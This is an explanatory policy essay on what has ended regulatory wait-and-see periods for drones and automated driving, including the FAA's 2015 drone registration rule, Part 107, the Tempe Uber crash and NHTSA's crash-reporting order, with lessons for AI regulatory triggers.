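# What has ended regulatory wait-and-see periods for new technologies, and what that implies for AI triggers

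## What a wait-and-see period is and what counts as its end

When a new technology reaches the public, the agency responsible for it can write rules at once, but many agencies watch first. In *Future-Proofing Law*, Chander (2017) contrasts people who favor precaution, and want rules that head off foreseeable risks, with people who favor wait-and-see, and want regulators to learn from experience before they step in. Legislators now face the same choice over artificial intelligence. Most of the evidence on how earlier waits ended comes from drones, automated driving, genetic testing and online platforms.

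A wait-and-see period is a stretch of time in which a regulator with power over a technology, or a legislature that could grant such power, knows about the technology but issues no binding rule specific to it. Ordinary law still applies during the wait, so someone hurt by a new gadget can sue the maker under the liability rules that cover a ladder. The period ends with the first binding, enforceable duty specific to the technology. Hearings do not end it, and neither do guidance and voluntary codes, which lawyers call soft law because no one can enforce them in court. The test is strict because an agency can easily hold a workshop or publish a list of principles, and counting those would make many long waits look short.

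A signal is evidence that could move a regulator to act, whether or not anyone promised to act on it. A trigger is a signal specified in advance, with a threshold and a response that follows when the evidence crosses it. For example, a run of battery fires in electric scooters is a signal, which a regulator can ignore without legal consequences. A statute would create a trigger if it required an agency to propose a rule within six months once reported fires passed twenty per million scooters sold.

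### Who pays for the delay

Some waits happen under permission, where people may use the technology while the regulator waits and the public bears the risk of delay. Others happen under prohibition, where the law bars the technology or requires case-by-case approval, and delay hurts the developers. Chander's example of permission is Tesla's Autopilot software, which Tesla sold in 2015 as a $2,500 download. The federal government required no prior approval of such features, so the release surprised its regulators. Chander's example of prohibition is sidewalk delivery robots, which existing law in some places banned. Starship Technologies, a robot company with its operations centered in Estonia, lobbied states and cities for permission, and in 2017 five American states passed laws allowing the robots.

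Different people wanted the wait to end in the two situations. In 2016 the US Commerce Department asked for comments on internet-connected household devices, which anyone could already sell. Privacy advocates asked for legal requirements, and IBM advised the department to wait and see. With the delivery robots, the company, Starship, wanted a law and got one that suited it. Its robot weighed about 40 pounds. A Wisconsin legislator apparently arrived at the state's 80-pound limit by doubling that figure, which excluded a competitor whose robots were slightly over the limit.

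Firms that already have permission sometimes ask for rules too. In *The Value of Waiting*, an essay for the Washington think tank American Enterprise Institute, Rinehart (2025) argues that Meta supports a federal law on children's apps because one federal statute is cheaper for the company than many state laws and court cases. An industry's request for regulation is therefore weak evidence that the technology has done harm.

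Whether a technology is permitted during the wait also affects what evidence regulators can gather. Accidents happen only where people use the technology, so a regulator who waits while it is banned will see few of them. That low count is weak evidence of how safe the technology would be in general use.

### The case for waiting

Rinehart's main argument borrows the idea of a real option from finance. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to invest later, and it is valuable because its holder can learn more before committing money. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a similar option and use it up when they adopt a rule, so the lost flexibility should count against the rule. In Rinehart's view, regulators also have tools they can use while they wait, including consumer protection and product recall powers and over 500 federal documents, such as regulations and standards, that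 already bear on AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds a related concern that rushing to regulate new technologies may sacrifice the generality that lets existing law cover them.

An invented example shows how the arithmetic works. Suppose a technology is equally likely to be harmful or harmless. If it is harmful, it does $10 million of damage a year for ten years. A rule would prevent all the damage and cost $4 million a year whether or not the technology is harmful. Once adopted, the rule stays for the full ten years. One year of ordinary use will show whether the technology is harmful.

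| Choice | Total cost if harmful ($m) | Total cost if harmless ($m) | Average ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt the rule | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Adopt the rule now | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 46 | 0 | 23 |

Waiting is much better than acting now, and acting now is better than never acting. Waiting allows at most one year of damage, and it avoids ten years of pointless compliance in the half of cases where the technology is harmless.

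Acting now can be cheaper than waiting if delay could cause a loss that no later rule can undo. Suppose that, if the technology is harmful, the first year without a rule also causes $100 million of permanent damage. Acting now still costs $40 million on average, because the rule also prevents that loss. Waiting costs $146 million if the technology is harmful and $73 million on average. Acting now becomes cheaper on average once the permanent loss exceeds $34 million. A one-in-ten chance of a $340 million loss has the same effect as a certain loss of $34 million.

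Some defenders of waiting accept this. Thierer (2022), in *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, argues for soft law in most cases but holds that precaution is most justified where harms are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic. Rinehart concedes less, and writes that for existential risks detection matters more than prevention. In the example, however, detection helps only if the warning comes before the loss, and the harm is revealed during the same year of use that causes it.

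The example also assumes that the regulator cannot repeal the rule. If the regulator can repeal it after a year when the technology proves harmless, acting now costs 40 or 4, an average of 22, which is slightly less than waiting. So the option argument depends largely on how hard rules are to undo. Thierer supports the view that they are hard to undo with a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated. The International Center for Law & Economics, which also favors forbearance, asks for expiry dates and compulsory reviews in future AI regulations. The more legislators adopted these, the weaker the reason for waiting would be.

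### Why control gets harder

Waiting also assumes that the regulator will still be able to act when the wait ends. David Collingridge questioned this in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), writing that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Morozov 2012, *The Collingridge Dilemma*). By the time the need is plain, he argued, change has become slow and expensive. The car is the standard illustration. In 1908 its design and use were still easy to change, but nobody could have predicted air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Decades later these problems were well known, but roads, suburbs and whole industries depended on the car as it was.

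Suppose that, in the example above, the technology has enough customers and lobbyists after a year to sometimes block a rule. Waiting is still the better choice only if the regulator has a better than 37 percent chance of getting the rule through. Some companies work to lower that chance. Margan describes, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, firms that enter a market where the law is unclear or hostile and grow fast enough that their users become a lobby against any ban. People in the trade call this Travis's law, after the former head of Uber.

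Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that the dilemma offers a false choice between knowing nothing and knowing too late, because people can partly predict the effects of most technologies. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were much easier to predict than those of a petrol car in 1908. Croy also objects to Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions that are quick and cheap to correct. Correctability costs money, and a developer who cannot predict the harms cannot tell how much to spend on it.

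The historical record suggests that waiting to regulate works better for some technologies than for others. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on forty years of environmental and safety regulation, reports considerable success where a new technology did damage through a familiar mechanism, such as a known pollutant. Regulators could let polluting cars onto the road and clean them up later because the environment could tolerate the delay. Control was harder where the risk depended on how people and institutions responded to the technology, and where the technology was a diffuse and loosely defined set of capabilities. On this basis, drones and automated cars should be easier cases, since they injure people mainly through collisions. Genetic tests and online platforms should be harder, because their harms depend on how people behave, such as how employers use test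 results or teenagers use feeds.

Waiting to regulate is more valuable when it preserves the ability to regulate later. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, therefore proposes a strategy of avoiding overregulation in the short term while giving government the information and legal powers to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

### Threats in place of rules

While they wait, agencies usually give speeches, send warning letters and hold private meetings to describe the conduct they expect. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended such informal threats for industries in a state of "high uncertainty". Wu argued that they are a sensible middle course, because a formal rule would lock in a guess about facts that are still changing, and ignoring the industry would give up public oversight at a critical time. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in settled industries.

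Brito (2014), in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, replied that an agency short of facts has other choices. It can open an inquiry, hold workshops, or start a rulemaking and drop it. That is a fair point about procedure, but an inquiry does not restrain anyone while it runs.

In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, Cortez (2014) made the objection to agency threats that matters most for how waiting periods end. Cortez argued that threats begin as a flexible holding position but harden into a weak default, which becomes outdated as the technology changes. Regulatory inertia is then hard to break without an outside shock, "usually a tragedy or some other massive failure". This might happen because companies design their products around the guidance, and an agency not facing a scandal has more urgent things to do. Cortez concluded that agencies should use threats only as a short prelude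 to binding law, and compared two American regulators to support this.

The bad example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. In 1989 it drafted a general policy on when software counts as a device. According to the FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022), use of medical software then grew exponentially, and the software became more varied and complex, until the draft was no longer adequate. The agency withdrew the draft in 2005 and by 2022 had not issued an overarching replacement. For lower-risk products it relies on enforcement discretion, choosing not to apply requirements it says it could apply. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the agency's new guidance for software that advises doctors, found that the guidance added worked examples of enforcement discretion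 but made no major change.

The situation is a little less bleak than Cortez described. The FDA has formally classified certain types of medical software and attached binding requirements to them, so the wait ended product by product, without a general rule. In 2016 Congress settled the status of some software functions by removing them from the legal definition of a device, and so from the FDA's jurisdiction. Kim (2026) traces the problem further back, to the classification of software as a medical device, which Kim calls the FDA's first misstep. On that view, a firmer rule would only have made the wrong category permanent.

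Cortez's good example was the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and its treatment of internet providers. In a 2004 speech, its chairman, Michael Powell, told the industry to respect four "Internet Freedoms", among them the freedom to use any application. The next year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company that was allegedly blocking internet calls, and closed the matter with a consent decree and a $15,000 payment. Brito stresses how little law this involved, since the company admitted no wrongdoing and never conceded that the FCC had any authority over the matter. Later in 2005 the FCC adopted a policy statement, which it enforced against the cable company Comcast in 2008. It lost in court in 2010 because it lacked jurisdiction, and issued a formal rule later that year.

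By the strict test, the waiting period ended with that rule, six years after the speech. The Madison River decree applied to only one company, and the policy statement turned out not to be binding. The comparison is useful because no tragedy forced the commission to act.

The model looks weaker in light of what happened next, which the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025) recounts. An appeals court rejected the 2010 approach in 2014. The FCC tried again in 2015 on a different legal footing, repealed its own rules in 2018, and brought them back in 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, set them aside because the statute had never given the FCC the power to make them. Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*, a legal news log of the case, records that the court refused a rehearing in March 2025 and that the rules' supporters decided in August not to go to the Supreme Court.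 The FCC, which Cortez praised, has therefore lost its rules, while the agency Cortez criticized still has a policy of sorts. Threats probably made the FCC's trouble worse, because as long as Madison River preferred paying $15,000 to fighting, no judge had reason to ask whether the commission had the authority it was using.

### Signals, and what an event does to a rule

Cortez says the signal that ends a wait-and-see period is "usually a tragedy". Four kinds of signal could end one. Political scientists call accidents that are sudden, harmful and widely reported focusing events. Lawsuits can make a company's internal documents public and put a monetary value on harm that a regulator has not addressed. Insurers can withdraw by excluding a risk, capping cover far below plausible losses or leaving the market. Scientific consensus, meaning agreement among the relevant experts that a harm is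 real or likely, is the one signal that could in principle come before anybody is hurt.

Such a signal may come shortly before a rule without having caused it. An event can be the cause, meaning that without it there would have been no rule, or none for years. It can be only the occasion, when a draft or settled policy already exists and the event gives officials the votes or the will to use it. Or it can be a justification that officials add afterwards for a decision they had already made, because an injured child is more persuasive than a cost estimate. Madison River was an occasion, since Powell had announced the principles the year before and the blocked calls gave the commission a company to apply them to.

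Dates are the main evidence for telling these apart. The relevant facts for each of the four technologies are when the regulator first knew of it, whether people could use it in the meantime, when the first binding duty arrived and what happened in between. An event is a strong candidate for the cause if no draft or legislative mandate came before it and the rule closely matches the details of the event. If a draft already existed, the event at most explains the rule's timing. Officials' explanations count for less, especially those they gave after the rule was issued.

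Four cases can refute a claim such as "only a disaster ends a wait", because one clear exception is enough, but they are too few to show how often any signal works. They are also not a random sample. All four became prominent enough for lawmakers and scholars to write about them at length, while a technology whose warning signs everyone ignored may have left hardly any record, so the cases probably make signals look more effective than they are. Signals within a single case also tend to arrive together, as when a lawsuit soon follows an accident, and we cannot observe what would have happened without one of them.

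## Drones: rules prompted by sightings and a statutory mandate

In the United States, drones went through both kinds of wait at once, prohibition for businesses and permission for hobbyists. From 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft and airspace, barred most businesses from flying drones but left hobbyists almost free to fly the same machines. The hobbyists' wait ended first, in December 2015, after a surge in reports of drones flying where they should not have been. The businesses' wait ended in June 2016, with a rule required by a 2012 law.

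### The 2007 policy and the 2012 Act

The FAA first addressed model aircraft in a 1981 circular of voluntary standards, under which hobbyists were to stay below 400 feet, keep away from populated areas and give way to manned aircraft (FAA, 2014). This soft law seems to have worked for about thirty years. *Drone Sightings and Close Encounters* (Gettinger and Holland Michel, 2015) describes incidents in that period as exceedingly rare, and attributes this to the small scale of the hobby and to the Academy of Model Aeronautics, a hobbyists' association older than the FAA, with its own safety rules and more than 2,500 clubs. The arrangement broke down when cheap camera drones arrived, because anyone who bought a Phantom, a popular model released in 2013, could fly it the same day without meeting anyone who knew the rules.

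The FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007) was a policy notice covering drones of all kinds. AVweb's *FAA Issues UAV Policy* explained it to pilots at the time. Government bodies needed an individual certificate for their drones, and the FAA had granted more than 50 in two years. Private operators needed an experimental airworthiness certificate, which is meant for research and testing, so in practice the policy shut out photographers, surveyors and delivery firms. Private pilots had pressed for limits. Their association, AOPA, reported in *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007) that the notice allowed nobody to fly a drone without specific authority and acknowledged that the FAA would have to develop new standards. The first general rule for commercial drones came nine years later.

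In the FAA Modernization and Reform Act of February 2012, Congress told the government to plan for the safe integration of civil drones into the national airspace by September 30, 2015. The Act also let the Transportation Department exempt particular commercial operators before general rules were ready, and the FAA granted the first exemptions in 2014.

The Act set a date for ending the wait for commercial drones, but section 336 continued it for hobbyists by forbidding the FAA to issue "any rule or regulation regarding a model aircraft". The ban protected people who flew purely for recreation, kept their aircraft under 55 pounds, gave way to manned aircraft, warned nearby airports and followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide community organization, a description that closely fitted the Academy of Model Aeronautics. The FAA could still penalize a hobbyist who endangered other aircraft.

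Meanwhile, a drone operator challenged the FAA's policy in an enforcement case. In 2011 Raphael Pirker flew a small foam aircraft around the University of Virginia to take photographs and video for pay. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells (2014), the FAA assessed a $10,000 penalty for careless and reckless flying. Pirker appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board, arguing that no aviation regulation covered model aircraft and that the FAA's policy notices were "not binding or enforceable". An administrative law judge sided with him in March 2014, which left the commercial ban with little legal basis for some months. In November the full board reversed the decision, holding that a drone is an aircraft and that the general ban on careless or reckless flying therefore applied. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting a violation.

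The FAA's victory was narrow because it rested on an old rule that covered all aircraft. The board did not settle whether the 2007 notice alone could stop a careful person from flying a drone for money. The FCC's policy statement on internet providers had a similar weakness, and in both cases a formal rule was the obvious remedy.

### The registration rule of December 2015

The FAA proposed that formal rule in February 2015 in *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2015). The draft covered the operation and registration of small drones and the certification of their operators. It would have changed little for hobbyists, apart from banning them from endangering other aircraft.

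In August 2015 the FAA issued a press release titled "Pilot Reports of Close Calls With Drones Soar in 2015", and the same month an employee leaked several hundred reports to *The Washington Post*. On October 19 the government announced that hobby drones would have to be registered like other aircraft, and a task force began designing a system. Gettinger and Holland Michel describe the task force as partly a direct response to the growing rate of incidents. The FAA published its rule, *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015), on December 16, eight weeks after the announcement, and it took effect five days later. Owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds had to register online, pay $5 and mark the aircraft with a number. Hobbyists who already had a drone had until February 19, 2016 to register.

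An American agency normally has to publish a draft rule and take comments on it before the rule binds anyone. The law lets it skip this step for "good cause", which includes cases where the delay would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. The FAA relied on that exception for its drone registration rule. It had received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone operations in 2014 and 1,133 in 2015 by December 9. It expected Americans to buy 1.6 million hobby drones in 2015, about half of them in the last quarter, and expected many of the buyers to know nothing about airspace. Registration would let the agency reach them before their first flight and let police trace owners afterwards. The agency added that its paper registry could not handle the volume.

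The forecast was probably the stronger part of this argument, because it explained why the rule had to come before Christmas. The FAA overstated the trend in the reports, writing that they had "escalated at an increasing rate" over the past several months, although its own monthly counts peaked in August.

| Reports received | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 16 | 36 | 30 | 41 | 41 | 33 |
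| 2015 | 132 | 128 | 193 | 127 | 137 | 96 |

Comparing the same month across years is fairer, since people fly less in cold weather, and on that comparison the autumn counts had roughly tripled. But the press release and the leak had both come in August 2015. An FAA spokesperson told Gettinger and Holland Michel that the rise came from more drone users and from greater awareness among the pilots and controllers who file reports. Some of the increase therefore came from attention to drones and some from sales. The FAA did not adjust for sales by converting its counts to a rate.

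The harm up to that point was small. The FAA listed seven incidents from 2015:

- In June, drones over a large wildfire in California forced four firefighting aircraft to land and stopped the air operation for two and a half hours. Officials put the cost of the failed mission at $10,000 to $15,000, not counting property burned in the meantime.
- In July, a drone kept aircraft away from another California fire for twenty minutes. Officers estimated that they could otherwise have stopped it at under 100 acres. Twenty vehicles burned.
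- Drones crashed on the White House grounds, in an empty section of the stands at the US Open tennis tournament, and in a football stadium in Kentucky.
- A drone brought down a power line in West Hollywood, which initially affected 640 customers.
- In Pasadena, debris from a falling drone cut and bruised an 11-month-old girl in a stroller. A hospital treated and released the child, the only person injured in the seven incidents.

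Registration was poorly suited to several of these incidents. Police already knew who had flown the drones at the White House, the tennis match, the stadium and the Pasadena film screening. A pilot who passes a drone at 3,000 feet cannot read a number on it, so a registration number helps only if someone recovers the drone. The FAA's argument about educating new owners therefore did more to justify the rule than the individual incidents did.

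The agency estimated that the new system would cost $56 million through 2020, compared with $383 million if it kept registering commercial drones on paper. The $327 million saving was the only benefit it quantified, and it did not estimate how many accidents the rule would prevent.

Even so, the sightings are a likely cause of the hobby rule. The FAA had no earlier plan to register hobbyists, had chosen for years not to require it, and was under a statute that directed it not to regulate them. It is hard to see why the agency would have taken that legal risk in autumn 2015 without the reports.

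### How many of the reports were near misses?

The quality of the sighting reports was in dispute from the start. The Academy of Model Aeronautics reviewed the 764 records behind the FAA's August press release. In *AMA Responds to the FAA's Drone Sighting Report*, it complained that the records included military crashes and a UFO sighting, that some did not involve drones, and that only a fraction were real close calls. It counted 27 explicit near misses, or 3.5 percent, after excluding every report that mentioned neither a near midair collision nor an evasive maneuver.

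Gettinger and Holland Michel started with more than 1,000 FAA reports and added some from the Interior Department. They corrected errors and removed duplicates, along with reports of drones that posed no risk to aircraft, such as those near stadiums. This left 921 incidents between December 2013 and September 2015. They classed 35.5 percent as close encounters, meaning that the incident met the FAA's definition of a near midair collision or that the drone came close enough to an aircraft to create a possible danger of collision. The other 64.5 percent were sightings, with no immediate threat.

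One analysis found ten times the share of near misses that the other did, in records that overlapped heavily, mostly because the two used different definitions. The FAA counts a near midair collision when two aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, or when a pilot reports a collision hazard. A crew may report that a drone passed 150 feet from the window without using the official phrase. In February 2015, a Delta crew flying into Los Angeles met a red drone at that distance, and the first officer called the encounter "uncomfortably close". Searching reports for particular words will miss some cases like that, and classifying them by distance depends on pilots' estimates of how far away a small object was.

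The two analyses nearly agree on the narrowest measure. Gettinger and Holland Michel found 28 incidents, 3 percent of their total, in which a pilot maneuvered to avoid a drone, and 51 in which the drone came within 50 feet. The Academy had an interest in low numbers because a rule would bind its members, while Bard's researchers had no such stake. But the Academy was right that the FAA had published raw reports as close calls.

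Nobody had settled what counted as a near miss, and lawmakers noticed the problem too. At a House hearing in October 2015, Representative Todd Rokita complained, "We don't know what we're talking about because we can't even quantify it". The government announced the registration plan twelve days later without waiting for a definition.

### Part 107, *Taylor v. Huerta* and Remote ID

The commercial rule, known as Part 107, followed in June 2016. It let people fly drones of up to 55 pounds for pay if they passed a test, kept the drone in sight and stayed low. *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*, from the law firm Knobbe Martens, notes that the FAA amended the rule in 2021 to allow some flights over people and at night.

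Part 107 came about nine months after the date set in the 2012 Act and covered only the easier part of what Congress had asked for. No accident prompted the rule. The draft predates the summer of 2015, and the FAA had conceded in 2007 that it would need new standards. The Act probably mattered most because it turned an open-ended intention into an obligation while businesses were already waiting for individual exemptions.

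John Taylor, a model aircraft hobbyist in Maryland, challenged the hobby rule without a lawyer eight days after it was published. In *Petition for Review*, Taylor (2015) quoted section 336 and argued that it forbade exactly this kind of rule. Taylor also alleged that the FAA had timed the rule to catch drones given as Christmas presents, which the agency more or less conceded in its own reasoning. The FAA responded that a much older statute already required every aircraft to be registered, so it was only ending its enforcement discretion and offering owners an easier way to comply.

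In May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed with Taylor in *Taylor v. Huerta* and threw out the rule as it applied to model aircraft. The agency lost because Congress had written the wait into law, so more convincing near-miss data would not have changed the result.

Congress then loosened the restrictions it had placed on the FAA in 2012. In December 2017, seven months after the court's decision, it restored the registration rule through a clause in the annual defense bill. In October 2018 it repealed section 336 and replaced it with a narrower exception for recreational flying, which left the FAA free to make rules on registration and remote identification. By then drones had spread from hobby clubs to toy shops, and Congress had an existing rule to reinstate.

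That opened the way for Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location while flying. Police can then find an operator without recovering the drone, which fixes the main defect of the registration number. The U.S. Code's *Integration of civil unmanned aircraft systems into national airspace system* traces the standards to a 2016 Act, passed while the model-aircraft ban was still in force. The FAA published the final rule in January 2021, four and a half years after the Act.

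The FAA's *Drone Normalization* (2026), a strategy report, describes this whole sequence as a deliberate "crawl-walk-run approach" that gathered data from small operations first. That description fits the exemptions and Part 107, but not the hobby rule, which the agency issued in eight weeks without the usual comment period and then lost in court.

### Gatwick, December 2018

The comparable event in Britain was far more dramatic. On the evening of December 19, 2018, staff at London's Gatwick airport reported drones near the runway. The airport closed on and off until December 21, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Police arrested two people, released them without charge, and closed the investigation in September 2019 without identifying a culprit. At one point a senior detective raised the possibility that there had been no drone, although the force later stood by its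 witnesses.

On March 13, 2019, less than three months after the Gatwick closure, the government widened the restricted zone around airports, where drones may not fly without permission, from 1 kilometer to about 5. The closure probably determined the timing of the change and may have determined the size of the new zone, but the government was regulating drones before it. British drone users already had binding duties under the 1-kilometer zone, which was less than a year old. The government had also begun consulting on further drone rules in July 2018, and it announced the wider zone in January 2019 in its reply to that consultation.

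The new zone also did little to prevent another incident like the one at Gatwick. Anyone who flew a drone over the runway in December was already breaking the 1-kilometer rule and would be unlikely to respect a 5-kilometer one. A wider zone mainly stops careless people and gives police an earlier reason to intervene. Ministers could adopt it quickly because they only had to change a number in an existing order.

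### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

Part 107 requires the pilot to see the drone, which rules out most package delivery and long inspections of pipelines or power lines unless the FAA grants a waiver. In May 2024, Congress told the FAA to write a general rule for such flights, known as Part 108. The U.S. Code's *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems* gave the agency four months to propose the rule and sixteen months after the proposal to finish it.

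The FAA missed the first deadline, in September 2024. A month later, members of both parties on the House Transportation Committee (2024) wrote to complain that the system of individual waivers was "not sustainable" and stifled innovation. They took the deadline for the final rule to be twenty months after the Act, or January 2026, which would have been right if the proposal had been on time. But that deadline ran from the date the FAA published its proposal, so the agency's delay moved it to December 7, 2026.

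*Unleashing American Drone Dominance* (2025), President Trump's executive order of June 6, 2025, called for a proposal within 30 days and a final rule within 240 days, "as appropriate". The FAA published the proposal on August 7, a month after the order's deadline and almost eleven months after the statute's. The 240 days ran out on February 1, 2026, without a final rule. Four days earlier, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) had reopened the proposal for comment. The missed date was a presidential target that the words "as appropriate" left flexible, and the statutory deadline for the final rule had not yet passed.

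The reopening concerned right-of-way rules. Under the proposal, drones flying under Part 108 would have the right of way over manned aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in busy airspace and over the most densely populated areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal mentioned right of way. Many commenters objected that it was impractical for manned aircraft to yield to drones. Others wanted every low-flying aircraft to broadcast its position.

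The final rule went to the White House's regulatory review office on July 10, 2026, and was still there on December 3, four days before the statutory deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). Until the rule is issued, companies need case-by-case approval to fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Because these flights are prohibited by default, the pressure to end the wait comes from industry and its supporters in Congress. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis for a Washington think tank, Badgi (2026) expects large gains for emergency response, inspection and logistics if the safety design is right. The dispute over right of way suggests that the safety design has also caused the delay.

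### Accidents, lawsuits, insurers and scientists

There were almost no drone accidents, in the strict sense, before the main American rules. None of the incidents the FAA listed in 2015 involved a drone colliding with a manned aircraft. The first confirmed collision in the United States came in September 2017, when a hobby drone hit an Army helicopter near New York and injured nobody. By then the registration rule was 21 months old and void for hobbyists. An intelligence official told Gettinger and Holland Michel that a catastrophic collision would provoke a regulatory "whiplash" that could seriously hamper the industry. The FAA acted before any such collision, in response to near misses and a sales forecast. This counts against Cortez's claim that breaking regulatory inertia usually takes a tragedy, although the FAA imposed only a light duty, a $5 registration.

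Lawsuits worked against regulation. Pirker and Taylor were drone users contesting the FAA's authority, and neither case involved an injured person or revealed hidden evidence of harm. Pirker's case may have made a formal rule more urgent by showing how weak the policy notice was. Information instead reached the public through press requests and the 2015 leak.

There is no sign that insurers withdrew from covering drones before any of these rules, and the FAA did not mention insurance among its reasons for acting immediately in 2015.

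There was also no scientific consensus. Analysts disagreed about how many near misses had occurred, and although researchers had simulated what a drone could do to a jet engine, they had not agreed on how likely a collision was.

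## Automated driving: deaths, crash reports and suspended permits

American drone rules came before any serious accident. In automated driving, people died before there were federal rules, and the federal government still has no standard for how well the software must drive, though it has required companies to report crashes since June 2021.

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human constantly watches the road. Regulators call Level 2 products, such as Tesla's Autopilot, driver assistance. At Level 4, the software does all the driving within a set area, as in Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis. Regulators call anything at Level 3 or above an automated driving system. Level 2 reached ordinary buyers in the mid-2010s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations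 for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026).

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, carmakers certify their own compliance, and states license drivers. The federal standards did not cover software that steers, so while regulators waited, a company was allowed to add it to an ordinary car and put the car on the road. A car without a brake pedal was prohibited unless its maker got an exemption, because the standards assumed a human driver.

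### Four rounds of guidance

NHTSA and its parent, the Department of Transportation, issued guidance in 2016, 2017, 2018 and 2020. The 2017 version listed 12 safety elements, such as how a car detects objects and how it falls back to a safe state, and encouraged developers to publish a self-assessment covering them. By late 2019 only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California alone, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes but cannot make rules. NHTSA published no evaluation of the self-assessments, so developers got no feedback and risked nothing by filing a poor one.

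The first widely reported American death came in May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck trailer in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Weeks earlier, Missy Cummings, an automation researcher, had urged a Senate committee to regulate AI in vehicles. After serving as senior safety adviser at NHTSA, Cummings wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that "neither my pleading nor Brown's death could stir the government to action." The agency did investigate Brown's crash, but closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect.

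### The Tempe crash

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. This death was harder to blame on a customer misusing a product, because Uber was testing the car on a public road with its own employee at the wheel.

The NTSB found from the car's data that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could only make a crash less severe, and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Uber had also switched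 off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and had cut the crew from two people to one.

The board named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory for anyone testing on public roads, and check whether each plan had adequate safeguards. The board accepted that nobody had a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings, but a regulator can review plans without one.

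NHTSA (2020) declined, replying that it was "not aware of any consensus" among developers about how to evaluate the information from a safety perspective. It called the voluntary approach the best and quickest way forward and promised to look again when there was more agreement. This argument is weak because the agency was waiting for agreement among the companies it would regulate, which had little reason to hurry, and because two states were already reviewing test plans without such agreement. Pennsylvania had received applications from six developers and had sent all six back for more documents or explanation before granting a permit.

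The Tempe crash did change some things. Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days later, but by November 2019 it had not changed its rules, and other developers could still test there as Uber had. Pennsylvania published voluntary testing guidance in July 2018, and members of the state's task force told investigators that the crash had significantly influenced it, though the task force had been set up in 2016 and the work was already under way. Uber changed the most. It hired safety managers, restored the Volvo braking system, put two operators in each car and kept to 25 miles per hour when it resumed testing in Pennsylvania.

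In December 2020, NHTSA issued an advance notice, *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), asking for comments on how it might define and assess the safety of automated driving. An advance notice is the earliest formal step toward a rule and binds nobody. By March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, there was still no standard way to evaluate driving systems from Level 2 to Level 4.

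### The reporting order of June 2021

On June 29, 2021, NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01. FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes* reported that the order went to 108 companies. It covered makers of Level 2 systems and makers and operators of automated driving systems. NHTSA used its existing power to demand information from the industry, so it did not have to propose a rule and wait for comments.

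A company must report a crash if it was serious enough and the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software gave up control just before impact. Serious crashes include those that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user (Mondaq, *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*). Companies originally had one day to report these, and could report minor crashes of automated driving systems monthly. A later amendment added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*). In 2025 the Trump administration loosened the reporting order and gave companies five days for serious crashes too.

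The order ended the federal wait-and-see period on reporting, if that period ends when a regulator imposes a binding, enforceable duty specific to the technology. It set no requirements for how the cars drive, so a company could comply fully however often its cars crashed.

The order is best understood as a duty to produce evidence. Before it, NHTSA learned of crashes mainly from news reports and complaints, and had told the NTSB that it could not judge safety information because there was no agreed method for doing so. The order gave NHTSA crash reports to work with, but companies do not have to report how many miles their systems drive, so it cannot calculate crash rates from them. The counts also depend on how closely each company monitors its cars, because a company whose cars automatically send it crash data will report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call.

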